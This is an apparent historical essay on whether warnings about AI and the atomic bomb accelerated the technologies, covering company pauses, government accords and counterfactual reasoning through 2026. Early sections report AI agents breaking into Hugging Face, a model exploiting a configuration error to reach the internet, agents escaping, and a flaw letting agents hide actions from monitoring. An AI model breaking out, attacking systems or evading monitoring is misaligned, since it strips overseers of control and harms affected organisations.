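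Anthropic changed its own safety policy in February 2026. The new version dropped the promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate, and the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it would publish safety plans and risk reports. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on leading models.

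That reason follows from the founding argument but makes the argument harder to test. A promise to pause matters most when a competitor is close behind, and Anthropic could have foreseen this competition in 2023. Its rivals had copied the written policy but had not slowed down enough for Anthropic to think it could pause without falling too far behind.

In June 2026, *When AI builds itself* described how Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own research. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced companies in more than one country stopped under the same conditions. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not consider this a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

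### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI was the first of the two to pause training that year, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models intended for release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, once OpenAI had tightened its security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

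Between those two pauses, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the whole industry to slow down. He argued for this because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because he feared that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself to the first of these steps.

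Altman soon agreed and said OpenAI would admit such evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but that research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Days later Altman said pacing did not mean stopping. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that OpenAI had begun writing a safety case, an explicit argument that the work was safe enough, before training runs likely to make its models much more capable.

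On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's initial training from November to January and would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It would also try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained leading model in research to make the next generation more capable. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models.

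### How much Anthropic influenced its rivals

The clearest sign of Anthropic's influence is that OpenAI, its main rival, followed its lead and promised to admit evaluators. The White House accord of late September recommended similar steps. The reviews can also be useful. In October two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs.

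In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, however, thezvi says that neither company has fully kept the promise. Employee-like access turned out to be expensive and awkward for companies with trade secrets to protect.

Amodei's influence on the pauses themselves is harder to find. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international system for slowing development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording and that Altman had already discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. The day before Amodei's essay, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had talked to his staff about pausing voluntarily alongside rivals. OpenAI's pauses followed break-ins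 and escapes by its own agents, which are a simpler explanation than Anthropic's example.

Anthropic's own delay suggests that a company will do little alone. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even if it stopped all work for six weeks, it would make as much progress in a year as it once would have made in 92 weeks, and smaller research projects in fact continued. Amodei also wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build its successor, over four times as long as the wait Anthropic is trying on its own. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he thinks six weeks is substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

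Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't see either the original date or the new one. It still argues that Anthropic delayed something, because the company's October share prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing models between September and November.

The earlier decision to restrict Claude Mythos seems to have set Anthropic back more. In October Amodei wrote that holding the model back from February to June had probably used up much of a lead of several months. This supports the claim that Anthropic can stay careful even when this puts it at a disadvantage.

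Anthropic has since acquired public shareholders, after raising $81 billion on the stock market in November. The bomb scientists lost control to the government that paid for their work, and Anthropic's founders could face similar pressure from investors. That pressure had not appeared by the day the six-week delay was announced, when the shares rose 15.9 percent. Investors may tolerate caution, or they may have thought the delay trivial. Tech Trenches offers another possible cause, that index funds had to buy the shares that day.

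### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk had helped found OpenAI because he distrusted Google. He came to distrust OpenAI too, so he set up xAI in March 2023. That same month, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. In July he said he would pause AI if he could, but that a pause was unrealistic, so xAI would try to build AI in a good way.

xAI was slow to adopt some of its rivals' precautions. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without the safety report that other leading companies usually published, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized it publicly. xAI published a report the following month. So pressure from other companies can get a reluctant one to act, at least when the demand is for a document. xAI also kept expanding, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that it raised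 $20 billion in a single funding round.

Ilya Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman as a member of OpenAI's board in November 2023 and regretted it within days. In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, he and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence. They said its only product would be a safe machine far more capable than people, and that having a single product would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure.

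Sutskever tried to avoid the commercial race that Amodei hoped to improve, but his company still competed for researchers, chips and money. By late 2025 it had released no product, so it had given rivals few practices to copy. In the invented example, it would be a fifth company that barely affected the other four. Sutskever's company might still have reduced the danger by hiring people who would otherwise have worked for less careful companies.

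Musk and Sutskever could each point to real faults in the existing companies, but founding a new one did not remove those companies and gave them another competitor to worry about.

### The charge of moderate accelerationism

In 2025 one critic called Anthropic's leading researchers "moderate accelerationists". The critic argued that they had sped up AI twice, first by enlarging GPT and then by founding a company that competed on capability, and that none of their safety work could make up for it. Training from human feedback made models easier to sell, but the critic thought it improved safety only superficially. The critic also thought customers and regulators would have forced any company to do something similar.

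thezvi objects to the race to the top from a different direction. By competing to build superintelligence, Anthropic encourages others to race towards that as well as towards better safety practices. It could also, as Amodei admits, exert some influence from second place. Since thezvi considers even Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate, a contest in which everyone copied them would still end in danger.

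A defender of Anthropic replied to the 2025 critic that leaving the leading models to people who did not care about the danger would be worse than losing some time. The defender agreed that the company's leaders had significantly sped up the timetable, but thought that one more engineer there would barely affect it and might do much more for safety. The two also disagreed about whether anyone could make such systems safe. The critic thought it was impossible and, if so, no amount of care by Anthropic would justify the lost time.

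The defender also thought earlier release had been better. Suppose the computing for a dangerous model costs $10 billion today, and that this price halves every two years. If nobody builds language models for six years, the price falls to $1.25 billion, and a rich company could go from its first weak model to the dangerous one almost at once. If companies start today, they can afford only weaker models at first, and everyone else has six years to get used to them.

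The critic answered that the boom after ChatGPT had also increased investment in chips. If the price halves every year as a result, the dangerous model costs $1.25 billion after only three years. In that case, starting early has given the world three years of experience with weak models but three fewer years to prepare. Neither side had a good way to measure how much the boom had sped up chipmaking.

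In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had made its own case for gradual release, arguing that using weaker systems first would give people and governments time to understand them, adapt the economy and write regulations. Sutskever said in late 2025 that he now gave more weight to releasing AI gradually.

Amodei's September essay weakens the argument as it applies to safety research. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, and compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. If he is right, the public may have gained from seeing those early models, but safety researchers gained much less. The main benefit of Anthropic's first years would then have been that it was among the leaders by 2026, when its models had become worth studying.

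## AI warnings addressed to governments, 2023–2026

An AI company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, so people who wanted the whole industry to slow down had to persuade governments. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted governments to set up new regulators, fund safety research, and impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it.

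Einstein had asked Roosevelt to support the research he was worried about, but neither the 2023 letter nor the 2023 statement asked a government to help build AI.

### What followed the 2023 letters

No leading company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. But on 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report any training run using more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was about five times the computing that outsiders estimated GPT-4 had needed, so the rule was meant for future models.

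Biden's order also supported building AI. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, a summary in the online AI policy archive AGORA, lists measures to improve American "innovation, competition, and leadership in AI" alongside protections for privacy and workers. The order also called for a memorandum on national security, which Biden signed a year later. According to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, he told the government to lead safe AI development and use AI to strengthen national security.

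The letters were only one influence on Biden. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president grew more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about an AI that escapes control. As with Reagan and *WarGames*, the film explains little, because White House officials had met the heads of the leading AI companies two months before it came out.

In November 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test models.

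The British institute grew out of a task force that the government had given £100 million in April 2023, partly to build Britain's own capabilities in large models. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just published an essay calling for a slower race to "God-like AI", became its chair in June and turned it towards safety.

The summits, however, moved away from safety. The one France hosted in Paris in February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI, and Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Trump had revoked Biden's order the month before, on his first day back in office, so the reporting rule lasted less than fifteen months. Both governments kept their institutes but removed the word "safety" from the names.

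### Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI smarter than people, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. His argument ran roughly as follows:

1. AGI is "strikingly plausible" by 2027. Once it can do AI research, it could soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
2. Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage.
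3. China could still get there first, by stealing American models or by building more chips and power stations.
4. No startup can guard or control such a system.
5. So the American government should take charge, and keep a lead long enough that it can afford to slow down for safety when the danger is greatest.

Aschenbrenner linked the danger directly to the race to build AGI, in which, he wrote, "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He also cited Fermi's withheld carbon measurement as a reason for AI companies to keep their own results secret. He was partly predicting, since he expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028 whether or not anyone took his advice. He also started an investment fund that bets on AGI, so he stood to gain from the boom he described.

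That November the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a similar program. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and the highest priority for AI in defense purchasing. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but critics replied that the commission had offered little evidence of this. The recommendation left out the danger of losing control of AGI, an important part of Aschenbrenner's warning.

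Some of the people behind the 2023 warnings opposed an American Manhattan Project for AI. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and two co-authors argued that such a project would alarm China and invite sabotage.

### The action plan and the Genesis Mission

The Trump administration described AI as a race, though Congress did not fund a crash program for AGI. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the July 2025 plan treats winning as a national security and economic imperative. Trump wrote in the plan that AI and similar breakthroughs could "reshape the global balance of power, spark entirely new industries". He also issued an order to speed up the construction of data centers and another to promote American AI abroad, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying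 Executive Orders*. The plan therefore links building AI to a danger, but the danger is that another country will lead. Under the plan, officials were also to test advanced models for national security risks, which is a much smaller measure but closer to what the signers of the 2023 warnings had wanted.

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order, calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He wrote that America was in "a race for global technology dominance". He directed the Department of Energy, which inherited the bomb laboratories, to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for training scientific models and running AI agents. The mission is a program to build AI, but its purpose is to speed up research in other sciences, and the order provided no new money. Nothing in the order depends on warnings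 that AI is dangerous.

### Whether China was sprinting

In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Belfield wrote that the sprint to AGI he feared would most likely be an American project motivated by fear of a Chinese one. He thought people worried about AI might support it if they saw even slightly more than a 10 percent chance of China reaching AGI first. He estimated that it would cost about $84 billion a year at 0.4 percent of GDP, the Manhattan Project's peak share.

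In mid-2025 Bank of America estimated that China would invest up to $98 billion in AI that year, more than half of it government money. This was about 0.5 percent of Chinese GDP, slightly more than Belfield's threshold, but much of it paid for ordinary cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together planned to invest around $320 billion in 2025, or about 1 percent of American GDP, though that figure also covers much besides AGI. If either country was sprinting by this measure, it was the United States, with private money.

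Chinese policy has focused more on using AI than on reaching AGI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan called "AI Plus", which aims for 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The Politburo did call in April 2023 for attention to developing general AI and preventing its risks, but the Chinese term can simply mean general-purpose AI. Whatever the government intends, the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said that they are pursuing AGI, as the American companies are.

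The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. AISI later estimated a similar lag for the best open-weight models on cyber tasks. A lag is poor evidence about intentions, because a country can race hard and still be behind, or stay close by copying. But it does show that China did not have the kind of lead that Americans imagined the Soviet Union had during the missile gap.

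The fear of China had a better basis than the fear of a German bomb after 1942, since Chinese companies were building advanced AI. The narrower claim that Beijing was running a crash program for AGI had little support. Belfield was right that an alarmed insider would call for an American project and that people would cite China as the reason. He also worried that the government would go ahead with it, but by December 2026 it had not.

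A country can keep its lead over even a real rival without going faster. Suppose American companies are 24 months from a dangerous model and Chinese companies are 31 months from one. If the Americans speed up and finish in 18 months, their lead grows from 7 months to 13. If they instead delay the Chinese by 6 months, their lead also grows to 13 months, but the dangerous model is still 24 months away. Restrictions on chip exports are an attempt to cause such a delay. Trump has pointed out the drawback that if Americans do not sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves" (quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

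The blog worldspiritsockpuppet objects to the idea of a race altogether. Its author compares AI companies and countries to cities that each hurry to pull a wooden horse through their gates before an enemy gets one. The cities are certainly racing, but nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, so winning may not be in anyone's interest.

### What Washington did in 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 seems to have influenced the Trump administration more than any open letter had. Axios reports that it pushed officials into "an unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper". On 2 June Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security. According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), he wanted to reduce burdensome regulation, protect American inventions from theft, and make government and private computer systems harder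 to attack. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the order. After Mythos, officials had specific software flaws to worry about, which they could respond to without deciding whether AI might one day end humanity.

The employees' petition for an international slowdown, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July. Its signers wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Two signers from OpenAI used the history of the bomb as a reason for restraint, whereas Aschenbrenner had used it as a reason to build. Leo Gao compared self-improving AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

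On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Each company promised to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's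 *US AI accord* points out, and its four commitments do not limit how fast a company can develop its models.

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leading members run the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon research and the federal personnel office, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Trump told it to make sure America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on risks, opportunities and the government's role. The force will also look at how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’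 for AI Policy* (2026). Choosing an intelligence chief fits securitization theory, but relying on existing powers does not, because the theory is about exceptional measures.

Clayton tied AI's dangers to the case for building it more plainly than the action plan or the Genesis order had. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), he told the Wall Street Journal that not being first would increase the risks, especially from adversaries, and said, "Being first will better enable us to address those risks." This is the better-us-than-them argument, made by a government official, and it works only if the United States uses its lead to reduce the risks.

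By early December the new bodies had done little that would slow AI development. The Justice Department set up its own task force on 5 November to work with Clayton's. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it is meant to protect American AI from foreign states, international criminals and fraudsters, so it mainly guards the technology as a valuable asset. On 3 December members of Clayton's task force met the companies that had signed the accord. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they meet these dates, outsiders will know more about how well they monitor their models, but the companies can still train the next model as soon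 as they like.

### The channel to Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. At the time, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 10 November Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the two governments also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He hoped the talks would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

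The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that China's state news agency said Xi had called on both countries to ensure AI "remains under human control". Back in Washington, Trump announced "joint guardrails" and said that superintelligence "may be too super", but gave no details. KJZZ reports that at the same briefing he promised to keep pushing for American data centers and to stop American companies from building them abroad.

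The alert system could help with the security dilemma. If an AI agent escapes in one country and attacks computers in the other, officials can ask whether it was an accident before they treat it as an act of war. The system is less useful for finding out whether the other side is racing, which was Belfield's main concern, because each government decides what to report and one with a secret program would not report it.

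### Reasons to build that need no warning

Governments had economic and military reasons to support AI years before the letters of 2023. In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the Pentagon began using AI to search drone footage. In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked Congress to raise civilian spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out.

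By the summer of 2026 the economic reasons were much stronger. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market depended on expectations about AI, and that a record third of American wealth was in those shares. A president who had never heard a warning about superintelligence would still have had good reason to want more data centers.

The timing also makes it unlikely that warnings about AI were the main cause of government support for building it. The warnings had the most influence in Washington in 2023 and 2024, when they were followed mainly by reporting rules and testing. Support for building AI then became more prominent under Trump, whose vice president mocked worries about safety. If fear of AI itself had been driving that support, the support should have been stronger under Biden.

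Warnings probably did affect what officials thought they were racing towards. A Manhattan Project for AGI makes little sense unless AGI is near and decisive, and many of the people who had argued for years that it was were also warning of its dangers. The commissioners of 2024 accepted the claim about AGI's power, but their worry was that China would build it first, not that people would lose control of it. The word "superintelligence" went through a similar change. Bostrom used it in 2014 as the title of a book warning about AI. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", which he meant as praise.

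## How much sooner the technology came because of the warnings

*Acceleration* is how much sooner a technology arrived than it would have if nobody had warned about it. The first atomic bomb exploded on 16 July 1945. If it would have exploded in July 1948 without the warnings, they accelerated it by three years. Nobody can observe when a technology would have arrived without the warnings, so any figure for acceleration depends on a guess.

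Any guess at how much sooner a warning brought the technology depends largely on when another government would have started without that warning. Suppose three governments independently started the same program in 1940, 1941 and 1950, and a warning prompted only the first. The warning caused the first program, but without it the second government would still have started a year later. If the same warning had also prompted the second government, then without it no program would have started until 1950, a delay of ten years.

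### Warnings that led to nothing

Szilard's warning is famous because a bomb followed it, whereas few people remember Viktor Maslov's 1941 appeal to the Soviet defense commissar, which led to nothing. In the comments on *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield grants that critics could accuse him of "selecting on the dependent variable", or choosing cases by their outcome.

Studying only programs that followed warnings can make warnings look influential even when they had no effect. Suppose governments hear warnings about 100 technologies and start programs to build 10 of them. They hear no warnings about another 100 and start programs to build 10 of those too. The warnings made no difference, but a historian who studies only the first 10 programs will find that an expert warned about the technology before each one began.

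Some programs that began because of alarm also produced nothing. One of Belfield's readers mentions the nuclear-powered airplane, which Carl Vinson, the longtime chairman of the Armed Services Committee, supported because he believed the Soviet Union was ahead. President Kennedy cancelled it in March 1961, after nearly 15 years and about $1 billion. Fear of a rival helped keep the program going but didn't make the technology arrive sooner, since nobody has ever put such an airplane into service.

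### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists who study single cases use *process tracing*, which means looking for evidence of each step between a supposed cause and its effect. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) complained that scholars often invoked the method without applying it rigorously, and offered a new framework. Two of the method's tests are useful here.

A *hoop test* is a condition that a true cause must meet. For example, if a letter caused a president's decision, he must have known its contents before he decided. A proposed cause that fails the test is almost certainly not a true cause, but passing proves little, since the president had also read many other things.

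A *smoking-gun test* looks for evidence that would be very surprising if the supposed cause were not the real one, such as a note in which the president says he is acting because of the letter. The name comes from finding a murder suspect holding a recently fired gun, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods. Finding such evidence strongly supports the supposed cause, but its absence doesn't rule the cause out, only weakens the case for it, because most causes leave no such evidence. An article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* adds that even a smoking gun does not exclude other explanations.

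Some invented numbers show how the tests differ. A historian thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a letter caused a decision.

- In the hoop test, a true cause passes 95 percent of the time and a false one 50 percent. Passing raises the historian's estimate to about 66 percent, and failing lowers it to 9.
- In the smoking-gun test, a true cause leaves the evidence 30 percent of the time and a false one 2 percent. Finding it raises the estimate to about 94 percent, and not finding it lowers the estimate only to 42.

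Neither test measures how much sooner the technology came. A cause can pass both and still have brought it forward by only a week, if somebody else was about to do the same thing.

### What Wellerstein and Belfield each remove

Roosevelt's uranium committee met only ten days after he heard about Einstein's letter, which is strong evidence that the letter led to the committee. However, Wellerstein told Grace that Sachs already knew about fission and was steering the president towards the subject, so the letter was Sachs's "final excuse" for getting Roosevelt's attention.

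The letter fails a hoop test as an explanation of the Manhattan Project. If it had started the rush to build a bomb, the work should have sped up after it arrived, but for two years it barely did. According to Wellerstein, the Americans had concluded by about 1941 that reactors were probably feasible but that a bomb would take too much effort. He adds that the letter could still have helped, because the committee kept several scientists interested in uranium who might otherwise have gone to other war work.

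The attack on Pearl Harbor also fails a hoop test as an explanation of the first big decision, because on 9 October 1941, two months before the attack, Roosevelt had already told Bush to move fast on research. The British report passes, because it had persuaded Bush by then. American entry into the war is still a good explanation of why Roosevelt approved the factories in 1942.

Belfield doesn't dispute any of this. In a reply to a reader, he writes that the United States did very little from 1939 until 1941, when a scientist came from Britain and persuaded the Americans. For his estimate of perhaps a decade, he imagines history without any of the physicists' advocacy or labor, while Wellerstein removes only one letter and the committee it led to.

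Belfield supports his figure mainly by looking at the other powers. He says Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all realized that a bomb would require a huge amount of money, labor and scarce material and would probably come too late for the war. None of them made an all-out effort before the war ended, so he treats that as the normal outcome and the American program as the exception that needs explaining.

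If no government had made a major effort to build the bomb before the war ended, it could plausibly have come a decade later. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. It had help from people who had worked at Los Alamos, and it already knew that a bomb would work. A country that started in 1947 without those advantages would probably have needed until the mid-1950s.

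The effect of a late start depends on how much would have been built by the end of the war. If the American program had started six months later, the plants would still have been mostly built by then, and Congress would probably have paid to finish them. If it had started three years later, there might have been only laboratories and plans, which a peacetime government could easily have left unfunded. A short delay in 1941 would therefore have set the technology back a few months, while a somewhat longer one could have set it back many years. Wellerstein's estimate of near zero fits the shorter delay, and Belfield's estimate of ten years fits the longer one.

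Belfield also thinks fear of the missile gap brought forward the development and stockpiling of American ICBMs by about five years. The claim about stockpiling can pass a hoop test, but the claim about development is harder to support because the American program began before the Gaither Report.

### The British memorandum and the French paper

The British report that Wellerstein treats as the turning point goes back to a warning, Frisch and Peierls's memorandum of 1940. The memorandum passes both tests better than Einstein's letter does. It revived research that Britain had nearly abandoned, and it led to the committee that wrote the report. So the report is evidence that warnings made little difference only if it would have been written without Frisch and Peierls.

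Weart lists the discoveries behind the bomb and the people who made each one. Three groups found that fission releases neutrons. Physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union worked out that a reactor would run if they could find a suitable moderator. Weart names only Frisch and Peierls for the discovery that a critical mass of uranium-235 was attainable. Anyone could have put numbers into the formula that Peierls had published in 1939, and someone presumably would have, but no one else is known to have done it by the spring of 1940. Of the three discoveries, this one therefore probably depended most on the particular people who made it, and removing a warning here would probably have caused the longest delay.

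The timing evidence is strongest for the French paper of 22 April 1939. Physicists in Germany approached officials within days, and it is hard to think of another reason for them to write at that moment. But this evidence supports only a small effect, because it shows that the paper caused approaches to officials, not that it caused bombs. The evidence for the effect of Einstein's letter is also strong for the first step and weaker for each later one.

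### The causes of modern AI that needed no warning

Four developments explain much of the recent progress in AI, and warnings fail a hoop test as the cause of any of them.

Graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once, improved because people bought them for video games. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin after training on two of these chips. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, every major technology company then invested in neural networks, and graphics processors became standard for AI research.

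In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a post by the safety researcher Paul Christiano, says that the transformer came from ordinary researchers working on language, and that Alec Radford's method of training transformers on large amounts of text had nothing to do with making AI safe. But Radford worked at OpenAI, which was founded partly because of warnings about AI.

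The fourth development was commercial demand. Another comment on the post quotes an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release. Nearly all of them wanted something useful or amusing, regardless of whether they thought AI might end the world.

Warnings could still have changed when somebody put these ingredients together, and how much money he had to do it with.

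### Removing one company at a time

Without DeepMind, no funded company in 2010 would have been openly aiming at AGI. Its absence would probably have had little direct effect on language models, because Google would still have had its Google Brain laboratory and the transformer did not come from DeepMind. The indirect effect could have been large, though, since OpenAI's founders were reacting to Google and DeepMind, and Altman might otherwise have had no reason to write to Musk in 2015.

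Without OpenAI, the most important thing missing would be GPT-3. Google was the obvious candidate to build a similar model because it had the transformer, the chips and the money, but its leaders had turned down a proposal for a single giant model. Google did build large language models by early 2022, but these came after GPT-3, so they are poor evidence of what it would have done without OpenAI's example. The same problem affects almost every candidate, because every large AI company has known since 2020 what OpenAI did.

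Some of the funding for AGI labs came from people who were worried about AI. One commenter in the discussion *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs* thinks the speed-up from this money was relatively tiny and that the people mattered more. The commenter adds that most of these people would have worked at OpenAI without the grant under discussion.

Anthropic is the hardest of the three to remove from the history, because without it, its founders would probably have stayed at OpenAI or moved to another company and kept enlarging models there. But OpenAI would have had one fewer competitor. In 2023 one forum user guessed that nine months of competition from Anthropic had shortened the time to AGI by three to five months, by forcing OpenAI to add features sooner. Another replied that it is a big leap from a product arriving some months early to AGI arriving the same number of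 months early.

### Christiano's case

The most detailed published argument concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought it was a necessary first step towards making AI safe. Critics say it mainly made AI profitable.

Christiano defends the work with several claims about what would have happened without it:

1. *Other methods worked nearly as well.* A company could have trained a chatbot to imitate good answers.
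2. *Others would have done it.* As models improved, the method became more valuable, and someone would have developed it once it mattered commercially.
3. *Safety researchers were few.* They made up a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution should be small too.
4. *A delay would partly undo itself.* People would have underestimated AI for longer and then hurried more when they found out.

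In a footnote, he makes what he calls a wild guess that he was probably among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, but not among the top 10. He guesses that he may have sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

His own account counts somewhat against the second claim. He says that before 2017 most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgments. If so, his team's success showed other researchers that it was practical, and without that success they would still have had a reason not to try.

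One critic in the comments attributes most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and compares its effect to $10 billion of investment in AI. The critic adds that only OpenAI and Anthropic had set up the method, and that most of Anthropic's people had come from OpenAI. Another commenter replies that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have built ChatGPT anyway. The critic objects that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stopped if Christiano had argued against it. Schulman's team is good evidence that ChatGPT would have been built anyway only if he would have gone ahead without hearing from the people he is supposed to replace.

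The commenters also cite two natural experiments, but both are weak evidence because more than one thing differed in each comparison. OpenAI trained one version of GPT-3.5 on highly rated answers and the next with full RLHF, and side-by-side comparisons reportedly showed modest differences. Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which behaved badly in public, seemed to have had no RLHF, and the critic took this as proof that RLHF was essential to a product. Another commenter blamed poor training in general, because the chatbot repeated itself in ways that even older models without RLHF did not.

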